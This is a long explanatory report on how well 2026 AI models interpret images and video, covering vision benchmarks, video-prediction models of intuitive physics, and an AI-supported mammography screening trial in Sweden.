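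Different mistakes can be useful when a person checks a machine's work. Suppose each misreads 5% of scenes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.25% of scenes. With an error consistency of 0.4, both will be wrong on 2.15%, nearly nine times as many. Such overlap is a problem for anyone who uses one network to check another, because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

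The opposing view is that unusual mistakes are a warning, because they suggest that a machine relies on clues that people don't use and that may be missing from an unfamiliar scene. The networks of 2018 did very well on ordinary photographs but failed on a new kind of noise. John Tsotsos described a similar worry to Quanta Magazine, that the correlations networks learn may not be enough to identify an object by looking at it from several angles.

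Success on the invented distortions doesn't fully resolve this worry, because the underlying photographs came from ImageNet and still showed objects in their usual surroundings. Li and colleagues think the models probably used the background as a clue. Water around an object is good evidence that it is a boat, but that clue is missing when the boat is parked in a driveway. Unusual mistakes also make a machine harder to supervise, because a person can't easily guess which scenes it will misread.

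Models may not need to make human-like mistakes to cope with new conditions. In the 2021 experiments, the models that coped better also made more human-like mistakes on only 5 of the 17 sets of altered pictures, and people handled all five better than the models did. Part of that relationship may come from how κ is calculated, since its highest possible value rises as a weak model's accuracy approaches a person's. On the other 12 sets, the more robust models' mistakes were no more human-like than those of the other models.

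Low error consistency is therefore weak evidence that a machine will fail in unfamiliar scenes. Testing the machine on boats in driveways, tools it has never seen and rooms with oddly placed furniture would give much better evidence, especially if people answered the same questions with time to look properly.

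## Tests that people find easy

An adult can follow a tangled line to its end, count the mugs on a table or spot the odd shape in a row without any special knowledge. Six benchmarks from 2026 test multimodal models on tasks like these. The best model's score ranges from 11% to 98% across the benchmarks, so anyone who cites only one can greatly understate or overstate the progress of machine vision.

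### Puzzles for children

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), released in January, contains 388 puzzles of 22 types, based on children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development. In one, tangled lines run from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver must work out which item goes in which bin. Other puzzles involve finding a figure's shadow or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7% over three runs, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Gemini scored only 13% on connecting lines and 20.5% on counting blocks, while the adults scored 89.5% and 100%.

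The comparison with children is rougher. Groups of 20 children aged three, six, ten and twelve, all from one school, had a 45-minute class period to do 20 of the puzzles. Gemini scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 percentage points, or four puzzles, lower than the six-year-olds. Most other models scored lower than the three-year-olds.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also published in January, used ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.3%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 67.3%. GPT-5 was weakest at tracking, which includes following paths and searching a grid for numbers in order. It scored 48.0% on tracking, compared with the children's 95.8%.

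In one family of models, a larger version did no better on KidVis. The version with 38 billion parameters scored 33.8%, and the one with 14 billion scored 34.1%. Larger models did score higher on BabyVision, where Qwen3-VL models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 13.1%, 17.4% and 22.2%. Size seems to help a little, but at that rate it would not have closed the gap with adults.

### Scanning, tracing and comparing

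*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 17 tasks that nobody can do in a single glance. Each task has five pictures. Some tasks involve scanning a whole picture to count things, such as the separate loops in a heap of rope. Others involve tracing a rope or a trail of footprints and listing the labels along it. The rest involve comparing details, for example to find every exact copy of an irregular shape. A program draws each puzzle with random positions and curves, so that no short description in words contains the answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into something that looks like a photograph.

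Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models, solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three items. GPT-5.5 solved two items with its reasoning turned off, and two when given the questions without the pictures.

The models' counts fell further short as the true number rose. When they had to list the stops along a path, they usually went wrong within the first two, and no model completed a list in 18 full runs of the test. When they compared two panels, they often answered that nothing was different. The scoring is strict, since a count of 13 scores zero when the answer is 14, but partial credit on the tracing tasks would have added little because the models went wrong so early.

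Zhang and colleagues then let three models work as agents that could write image-processing code, run it and look at the results. GPT-5.5's score rose to 37.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 50.6%. Most of the improvement was on comparing tasks, where a program can cut out a shape and measure it. Tracing improved much less. Even with code, GPT-5.5 solved only 1 of the 25 tracing items and Fable 5 solved 10, and no agent solved any of the tangled loops.

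The agents needed 12 to 15 minutes per picture and were poor at checking their own work. In one garden maze, an agent's code classified a shadowed hedge as an open corridor. The agent drew the resulting route on the picture and accepted it, even though it ran through the hedge.

### Misspelled words and hidden animals

*HumanSightBench*, which ByteDance released in November, has 2,876 questions about pictures from the web. Of these, 71% involve reading text or interpreting shapes and charts. A question entered the set only if three adults, who could zoom in, each answered it correctly on their own within 60 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three tries. It scored 84% on line tracing but only 27.5% on counting.

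One question has a speech bubble with the misspelled word "cirto". Four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. Another involves counting the rings that are the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. It is hard to see how three adults each counted 106 rings within 60 seconds unless the layout allowed a shortcut, so a few of the counting questions may be harder for people than the rules imply.

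*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can see a whole that no single part reveals, such as a word formed by the layout of a landscape. The best of 11 models averaged 29.7% across twelve kinds of picture. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample, so people also find much of the test hard. People recognized 83% of the words hidden in scenes, while no model recognized more than 8.4%. But the best model recognized 88% of animals reduced to sparse black-and-white patches, compared with 71% for people. The newer GPT-5.5 averaged 15.6%, below GPT-5.1's 22.3%.

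### One try, three tries and sixteen tries

These scores measure success in different ways. The ActiveVision figures are pass@1, the share of items that a model gets right on a single try. The *HumanSightBench* figures are pass@3, which counts an item as solved if at least one of three tries is right. A model with a 30% chance of success on each try at every item would fail all three tries 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and score 65.7% on pass@3, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score. GPT-6 Astra's average on a single try could have been as low as 21.9%, if it got each solved item right on only one of the three tries, or as high as 65.6%, if it got them right on all three.

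The main measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, family pass^4, is much stricter. The exam's 544 questions form 136 families of four variants. In one family, for example, one variant requires the model to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another requires it to list the colour of every vowel in a different phrase. Family pass^4 is the share of families in which a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

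Small error rates grow quickly over 16 tries, but how quickly depends on the kind of error. Imagine two models that both score 98% on pass@1:

- **Random slips.** The first model has a 2% chance of a mistake on every try. It gets through 16 tries without a mistake 72.4% of the time (0.98^16).
- **Fixed blind spots.** The second model always fails the same 2% of questions and never fails the others. If those questions are spread at random over the families, it passes 92.2% of families (0.98^4), because repeating a question adds no new risk.

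GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on pass@1 and 92.4% on family pass^4. It nearly always failed the same questions, since giving it four tries at a question instead of one raised its chance of at least one correct answer only to 97.9%. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues compared, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only on some tries.

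Users can catch random slips by running the model again and comparing the answers. This doesn't work for a blind spot, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and that consistency looks like confidence.

Kelly and colleagues gave each model six tries per question and calculated the chance that four tries picked at random would all be right. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude it, so a model that makes one mistake on one variant loses two-thirds of the credit for the whole family.

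People got 90.8% of single answers right, but nobody has measured their family pass^4. If their mistakes were random and equally likely on every question, they would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time (0.908^16). They would do better if they made most of their mistakes on a few questions, or learned from the first variant.

Many of the human mistakes had little to do with sight. The raters had no calculators or copy-and-paste, and about two-fifths of the questions contain no picture. One question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty. People got 84% right in vision and 76% in mathematics and rule-following on the full list of candidate questions, before Kelly and colleagues removed the harder ones.

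### Why the scores disagree

Scores differ between the tests partly because the tests covered different models. GPT-5.5 was the best model on ActiveVision in July, while *Humanity's First Exam* includes models that came out months later. But a single model's scores also vary greatly from test to test.

| Model | ActiveVision, pass@1 | *HumanSightBench*, pass@3 | *Humanity's First Exam*, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
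| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | not tested | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | not tested | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | not tested | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 37.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 65.6% | 96.8% |

The questions without pictures raise the scores in the last column somewhat, since most models do better on text. The way researchers chose the questions probably matters more. For *HumanSightBench*, they removed questions that models had "saturated", without stating which models they used or how high a score counted as saturation. A filter like this can produce almost any score. If a model answers 98% of 10,000 everyday questions correctly, it gets 200 wrong. Removing 9,500 of the questions it got right leaves 500, and its score drops to 60% even though its vision hasn't changed.

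Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that models got wrong, but their rule was looser. They kept a question if any model in a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. A question that most models nearly always answered correctly could therefore stay in, which helps explain why scores on this exam are so much higher.

Selection works in the opposite direction for people, raising their scores. The raters for *Humanity's First Exam* got 80.3% of answers right on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% on the 136 that remained. The researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved, along with many that were ambiguous or had other faults. *HumanSightBench* kept only questions that all three adults answered correctly, so their score on the final set would be close to 100% by design. A fourth person would presumably miss some. The benchmark sensibly reports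 no overall human score, but if a reader assumes it is 100% and subtracts 65.6%, the filtering helped create the resulting gap.

Zhang and colleagues used a program to generate the puzzles in ActiveVision instead of picking individual puzzles that models had failed, so the low scores apply to whole kinds of task. But they chose those kinds of task because they suspected that models would be bad at them, and people rarely need to do things like trace ropes through a tangle. The scores are good evidence of a weakness in the models of July 2026, but we can't infer much from them about how often that weakness would cause trouble in an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

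None of these tests therefore measures how often models make mistakes in everyday life. To measure that, researchers would need to draw questions at random from scenes that people encounter, and have people and models answer them under the same conditions. The tests are better for identifying weak skills and comparing models on the same questions.

### Progress within 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* has 51 families of vision questions, which involve counting objects, naming colours, reading text, following arrows and reading charts. On these questions, Claude Fable 5.1 had a family pass^4 score of 30.5%, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. All four models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions on July 26, and the results appeared in November, so each improvement took less than four months.

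Comparisons with older models would be less fair. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on the panel that helped choose the questions, so the exam has more questions that target their weaknesses than it would by chance. A later model with different weaknesses would score higher even if it were no better overall. The two pairs of models above mostly avoid this problem because none of the four was on the panel.

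The size of the jumps is still uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain amounts to only about eight of the 51 families. Refusals count as failures, and Fable 5.1 refused 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5.2. But refusals lowered Fable 5.1's score on the whole exam by only 4.5 points, so they can explain only a small part of the 32-point gain.

Line tracing seems to have improved even faster. On *HumanSightBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 25 line-tracing questions (28%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 21 (84%). That is a small set of questions, but the rise is too large to be luck. Scores for recognizing contours rose from 25% to 69%, while scores for counting rose only from 10.7% to 27.5%.

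This makes the January and July results a poor guide to the best models of December. Gemini 3 Pro scored the 49.7% on BabyVision, and Zhang and colleagues tested nothing from the GPT-6 series. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, although a gain on one benchmark's mostly simple lines may not carry over to the other's heaped ropes. The counting results suggest that the weaknesses may not all disappear together.

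### Does looking only once explain the failures?

Kelly and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, sort the wrong answers by cause. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of them, mostly misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the models tested. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of perceptual errors at 72%.

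In 40% of the misses, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 16%, the model made a mistake about an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another, such as a key in a bunch.

Letting models reason for longer helped much less with vision than with other skills. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score in mathematics and rule-following rose from 55.1% to 97.5% of families, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all 18 models, the extra effort added an average of 29.7 points in logical deduction and 1.9 points in counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9% when it reasoned more. On ActiveVision, increasing GPT-5.5's effort from none to the maximum raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied the cost of each item nearly a hundredfold.

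Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they don't look again. A person counting sheep in a field looks at one part of the field at a time, keeps track of what they have covered and goes back if they are unsure. Psychologists call this active vision. A typical multimodal model turns the picture into tokens only once. If the tokens don't record exactly where two ropes cross, further reasoning can't recover it. People also do much worse when they can't look around, as the experiments with 80-millisecond glimpses showed.

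Chen and colleagues propose a related cause, which they call the verbalization bottleneck. On their account, models translate a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, which preserves "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of a line. They trained a small model on 1,400 extra puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, while its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. This is consistent with the training having mainly improved reasoning in words, although a short training run on a small model isn't enough to confirm it.

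Both explanations are incomplete, because attention lets a model go back to the picture tokens with each new word of its answer. It could in principle inspect one region, reach a provisional conclusion and then turn to the next. Zhang and colleagues concede this, so they treat active looking as a question about what models do rather than how engineers built them. However, a model with fixed tokens cannot get more detail than the first pass recorded.

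The agents provide a partial test of the idea because they could look at the images again. The agent running GPT-5.5 opened images an average of 18 times per item, including crops and processed versions, and scored 37.6%, compared with 10.6% for the same model without tools. So the images contained information that the model had been missing. But the agents also relied partly on code, and they still failed most of the tracing tasks and all of the tangled loops. Looking again doesn't help much if a model can't recognize a visible mistake, as with the route through the hedge.

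Recent progress is harder to reconcile with a fixed limit. At low effort and without tools, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 83.7% of the vision families, and it averaged only 14 tokens of reasoning per question across the exam. It could not have done so well if the single pass over the picture made such tasks impossible. OpenAI has not published the model's design, so it may process pictures in some new way. It may also extract more from the first pass, which would make a second pass unnecessary for a picture of four coffee mugs, though perhaps not for one of 106 rings.

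The way failures cluster is also evidence against a missing skill. When one of the top 12 models failed a family, it usually had trouble with only one of the four variants and got the other three right on all six tries. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few errors. A model that couldn't judge spatial relations would fail all four, so these models have the skill, but something about particular pictures makes them fail.

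Expectation explains some errors better than a lack of looking does. "Grito" is a real word and "cirto" is not. Wang and colleagues found that models shown a five-legged cat tended to give it four legs. In 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A second look might catch such mistakes, but only if the model gave more weight to what it saw than to what it expected. Wang and colleagues also suspect that cutting pictures into squares breaks up continuous lines. That may have contributed to poor tracing in earlier models, but it cannot be a firm barrier if GPT-6 Astra also does this, as most models do.

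Looking only once is therefore a good explanation for failures in crowded scenes, where models undercount more as the number of objects rises and where scores have improved least. It explains less about failures to trace simple lines, where scores rose greatly between two models released in the same year. A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same natural photographs with and without the ability to zoom and crop, and would not let it write code in either case. If the missing ability is repeated looking, engineers already know several ways to provide it, and failures on these tests would be a weak reason to expect human-level interpretation to take decades.

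## Understanding events, physical causes and intentions

Much of visual interpretation involves inferring things a picture doesn't show, such as what happened a minute earlier, whether a sofa will fit through a door or why someone has stopped running. Counting and tracing puzzles don't require such inference, because the whole answer is in the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests it with 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips.

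Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers discarded 85% of them. They rejected questions that could be answered from a close-up of the right part of the picture, that needed specialist knowledge, or that they disagreed on. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts as correct only if it contains every required fact.

| Kind of inference | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
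| Time and cause | What will this fish hit if it keeps swimming the same way? | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Objects and space | Would a car fit between these two parked ones? | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| People | Why did this person stop running after the bus? | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and consequences | What is on the hidden label, given the labels beside it? | 89.2% | 55.6% |

Twenty people averaged 93.1% overall. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% when given the questions without the pictures. Reviewers kept only questions on which they agreed, which raises the human score somewhat. But none of the stated reasons for discarding questions involved models' answers, so the models' scores don't have the downward bias that filtering caused in *HumanSightBench*.

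Some of the reference answers are debatable. GPT-6 Astra said an earthquake had probably caused a heap of broken gravestones, and the grader marked this wrong because the official answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. Scores are also rising quickly, from 31.2% for GPT-6 Sol to 46.6% for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Missing a clue or misjudging what it means

Most failures on this benchmark were errors of perception (53%) or inference (41%), but the two are hard to separate. The most common cause, missing a decisive clue, accounted for 21% of all failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* counts this as an inference error, although the clue is often in plain view.

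One picture shows a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air. When asked what would have to happen for it to move by itself, GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn the wheels. It may have failed to notice that the robot was upside down, or noticed and failed to see why that mattered. If missed clues count as perceptual failures, perception accounts for 74% of failures and inference for 20%. Logical failures make up 5% whether missed clues are classed as failures of perception or inference. The labels are also uncertain because Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the official answer and the model's answer, without the picture.

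Most kinds of mistake became less common when models worked as agents that could crop and zoom, and failures on the same questions fell from 944 to 759. But models treated things that overlap in the picture as if they lined up in space almost as often as before, with 101 such failures compared with 102. For example, GPT-6 Astra said that a "T" falling off a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign, but the stop sign was not directly below it. Although zooming in on a photograph doesn't add depth, people answer these questions from the same photographs, so the photographs must contain enough information to judge depth.

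### Reading intentions

Questions about people were the hardest category for 21 of the 25 models. Most questions about what someone believes or wants use video, because intentions show in what people do over time. On these questions, 39% of failures came from missing a clue and 22% from misidentifying someone or something, both of which happened before the model had to work out anyone's state of mind. Only 23% came from misreading the intention or feeling itself.

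One question is about a man in green who isn't crossing a road although nothing blocks his way. GPT-6 Sol answered that he was walking along with a parade, but he had stopped to photograph the marching band and was holding a phone or camera in both hands. A viewer who notices the device needs little reasoning about his mind to infer why he stopped. Better perception should therefore help models read intentions, though it won't be enough where the evidence is subtle.

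Reviewers agreed on the official answers to such questions without asking the people in the clips what they were thinking. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would therefore judge intentions about as well as an attentive stranger does, which is a reasonable standard for everyday interpretation.

### Longer clips and the layout of a place

On average, models scored 7.3 points lower on video than on images, while people scored 2.2 points lower. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that video itself is harder for models. But many models receive much less of the video than people do. GPT-6 Astra receives two still frames per second, up to 500 in total, so for the longest clip, which lasts 28 minutes, it receives one frame every 3.4 seconds. Cutting the limit to 10 frames lowered its score by 17.9 points.

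People also do worse with fewer frames. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked people to match computer-generated video with the sound that was in time with it. They were right 95.0% of the time at 30 frames per second, but 72.1% at two. Some of the gap on video may therefore come from the cost of processing frames, which falls as computing gets cheaper. There is less evidence about long video. Half the clips in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* last 76 seconds or less, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to whether the model could follow a whole afternoon in a kitchen.

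Models differ greatly in how well they judge spatial layout. On 27 questions about what a person or object could reach, GPT-6 Astra got 6 right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 16, although GPT-6 Astra was better overall. The sample is small, but it suggests that GPT-6 Astra's weakness isn't common to all multimodal models. In MindCube, a test that Epoch AI tracks, a model has to work out from a few views of a place where things are, including things out of sight. People score about 95% on a subset of the questions, and leading models have scored far lower.

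### Possible and impossible events

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so developmental psychologists show them one event that could happen and one that couldn't, and measure how long they look at each. Looking longer at the impossible event suggests that it surprised them. Researchers call this the violation-of-expectation method.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, applied the method to machines with 1,416 computer-generated clips. The clips test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick obstacle on it or is clear, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on:

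| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| **Obstacle on the path** | possible | impossible |
| **Clear path** | impossible | possible |

Each movement is possible in one version and impossible in the other. A system that always judged straight movement to be normal would therefore get exactly half the clips right.

Three people rated each clip, and the majority was right 96.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The best multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, and the best video-prediction model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%. These were the models' best results over many runs, so they may be slightly too high. In the first version of the test, *IntPhys* (2018), people too made more mistakes when the impossible event happened out of sight.

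Other tests of 2025 models gave mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the intuitive-physics questions in *WorldBench* (2026), but its 49.7% was only slightly better than chance. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 answered 70% of questions about levers correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The difference may be partly because textbooks discuss levers at length, while few people write down that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a box.

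Multimodal models have since improved a lot on *IntPhys 2*. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, from a public dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. If these scores are comparable with the 2025 ones, the gap between the best multimodal model and people narrowed from 41 points to 19 in about a year and a half. The dashboard may have used different clips or instructions, but those differences are unlikely to explain a rise of over 20 points.

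### How a video-prediction model learns

V-JEPA 2, which Meta developed, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Its self-supervised training repeats these steps:

1. A program cuts a short clip into blocks, each typically 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long. A clip of 16 frames, each 224 pixels square, gives 1,568 blocks.
2. The program hides many of the blocks. A network called the student turns the remaining ones into lists of numbers, known as features.
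3. A second network, the predictor, uses the student's features to predict the features of the hidden blocks.
4. A third network, the teacher, processes the whole clip and produces the features that the predictor should have predicted.
5. The program calculates the average difference between the predicted features and the teacher's, then adjusts the student and the predictor to reduce it. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so they change slowly.

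Predicting features has an advantage over predicting pixels because features can leave out details that nobody can predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and still represent the tree. A network that predicts pixels is penalized for each leaf it misplaces. However, the teacher could produce the same features for every block, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Updating the teacher slowly, without training it directly to make the predictions easier, helps prevent this.

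To measure surprise, researchers give the trained network the beginning of a clip and compare its prediction with the features of what actually comes next. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair of clips as

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average prediction error. If S is above zero, the network has told the two clips apart correctly.

A multimodal model takes the same test by processing the frames together with a written question and answering in words, such as "No, the ball went through the wall." It doesn't have to predict the next frame. V-JEPA 2 doesn't produce words on its own, so researchers can only measure its prediction error or train another network to interpret its features. The two designs can also be combined. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) connected its video network to a language model, which could then answer questions about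 video.

### What the prediction error measures

Villar-Corrales and colleagues have found a flaw in the first *IntPhys* test, on which a V-JEPA model had scored 98.3%. That score had looked like strong evidence that a network can learn physics by predicting video. The test's designers made some of the impossible clips by joining the beginning of one computer-generated video to the end of another. The background noise, too faint for a person to notice, differed between the two videos and so changed at the join. A simple program that looked only for this change identified the impossible clip in 99.8% of pairs.

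They repaired the clips so that the noise no longer changed, and tested several video-prediction models again, including their own, AVJ-WM.

| Model | First *IntPhys*, original | First *IntPhys*, repaired | *IntPhys 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (version H) | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (version G) | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |

The models still did better than chance on the repaired clips, so they had learned something about how objects behave. On *IntPhys 2*, none of them did reliably better than guessing. They also had an easier task than the multimodal models, because they compared two clips instead of judging each one alone.

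The prediction error can also reflect something other than physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping produced the larger average error in both cases, even though a ball should stop on a solid platform. The network may have expected the ball to keep moving. When the researchers classified clips as impossible if their error exceeded a single threshold, they wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip of a ball landing normally on the platform.

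To check whether the error appears at the right place and time, Xu and Cai marked the part of each clip where the violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. In an early version of a small model trained on children's head-camera video, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model got the pair right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture.

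A network with a poor surprise score may still have learned something about physics. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to tell possible clips from impossible ones using the features of existing video models. A scene in *IntPhys 2* counted as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. The small networks got 66.0% of scenes right with V-JEPA 2's features and 73.9% with those of VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden pixels, but the results varied too much between runs to establish which is better. Because the small networks learned from labelled examples and may have found shortcuts, these scores are not comparable with those of models that had no such training. They still suggest that the features contain useful physical information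 that the prediction error mostly doesn't reveal.

### Prediction or scale

Yann LeCun, who proposed the design behind V-JEPA, is the best-known advocate of learning by prediction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* mentioned reports that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue human-level intelligence without relying on language models. The case for prediction is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, because nobody bothers to write it down, but video contains that knowledge, and a network has to learn some of it to predict what comes next. A system that can predict the results of different actions can use those predictions to plan.

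Other researchers expect multimodal models to acquire the same understanding as developers train larger ones on more pictures, video and text. On this view, a model can learn that hidden objects still exist from the many questions and descriptions that make sense only if they do. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) takes a third position. If it is right, training on more video won't be enough, whatever the model's design.

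The rise in multimodal models' scores on *IntPhys 2* is evidence against the strong claim that machines need a design like V-JEPA's to understand physical events. The evidence is inconclusive because OpenAI and Google have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, and the training may have included predicting video. The comparison is also unequal, because the leading multimodal models are almost certainly far larger than the largest video-prediction model in the table, which has about two billion weights. Nobody has published a test of the two approaches using the same video and amount of computing.

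Results were closer on IntPhys-X, a test by Villar-Corrales and colleagues in which a system must match sounds to pictures of the same event. Their prediction model JEP-AV, with only 304 million weights, averaged 65.5% on the basic tasks, compared with 65.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.8% for people. JEP-AV was much better at matching the timing of computer-generated sounds and pictures (83.7% against 55.2%), while Gemini was better at recognizing materials in real recordings (79.0% against 66.6%). But Gemini's score for materials fell to 58.5% on computer-generated pairs that differed only in material, so it may have relied on memorized sounds of familiar objects.

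Both approaches failed the task that depends most on imagining a sequence of events. A ball is under one of three cups, and the system first learns which sound goes with which movement of the cups. It then hears a series of sounds and has to work out where the ball ends up. People got 84.4% right, and no model did better than chance. AVJ-WM, a model built specifically to predict what comes next, scored 51.2%. It also struggled to plan longer routes through simulated houses, reaching 92% of goals about two seconds away but only 1.7% of goals in other rooms 5 to 10 metres away.

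So far, multimodal models have scored higher than video-prediction networks at recognizing impossible events, but neither approach leads at following a chain of unseen events. The dispute matters less for forecasting than it may seem, because developers can combine the two. If larger multimodal models stop improving at tasks like the three cups, developers can add a video-prediction network, as Meta has already done in a simple form. Human-level interpretation would take much longer if the combination also failed, and researchers have not yet published tests of a large version.

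## Machine vision at work in hospitals, cars and robots

Benchmarks use pictures and clips chosen by researchers, but machines in a breast clinic or on a public road have to interpret whatever they encounter, and their mistakes can injure people. Organizations still choose where to use machine vision, though, and they usually add human supervision or extra sensors. A good record is therefore evidence that the whole system is reliable in one setting, but much weaker evidence of how well the machine would interpret scenes in another.

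### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Some of the best evidence from medicine comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays), and later excluded 19 of the women. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, so any large difference in results probably comes from how radiologists read the images.

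In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, an AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas, but the radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests. The trial therefore compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who didn't, rather than AI alone with people.

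Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the full results in The Lancet:

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

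An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening. The rates in the table equate to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the data are consistent with anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not make this rate appreciably worse, and it succeeded.

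The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret. The same figures imply that radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening with AI (about 338 versus 262), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some women from worse disease, but others may have had tumours too slow-growing to harm them. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, which is a sign of real benefit.

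The 73.8% is also probably too high. The AI group had about 420 known cancers and the other group about 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. If the other group had 65 more cancers that nobody had found yet, its radiologists detected only about 62% of the total.

A trial has to be very large to measure such rare events. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

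### AI reading mammograms alone

Other studies have tested programs without a radiologist, on mammograms whose outcomes were already known. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers ran a program on 13,896 past examinations, 1,254 of them from women with cancer. They set the program to give as many false alarms as the first of the two radiologists who had originally read each image. It then detected 68.3% of the cancers, compared with the radiologist's 68.6%. The program nearly matched one radiologist, but screening programmes normally use two.

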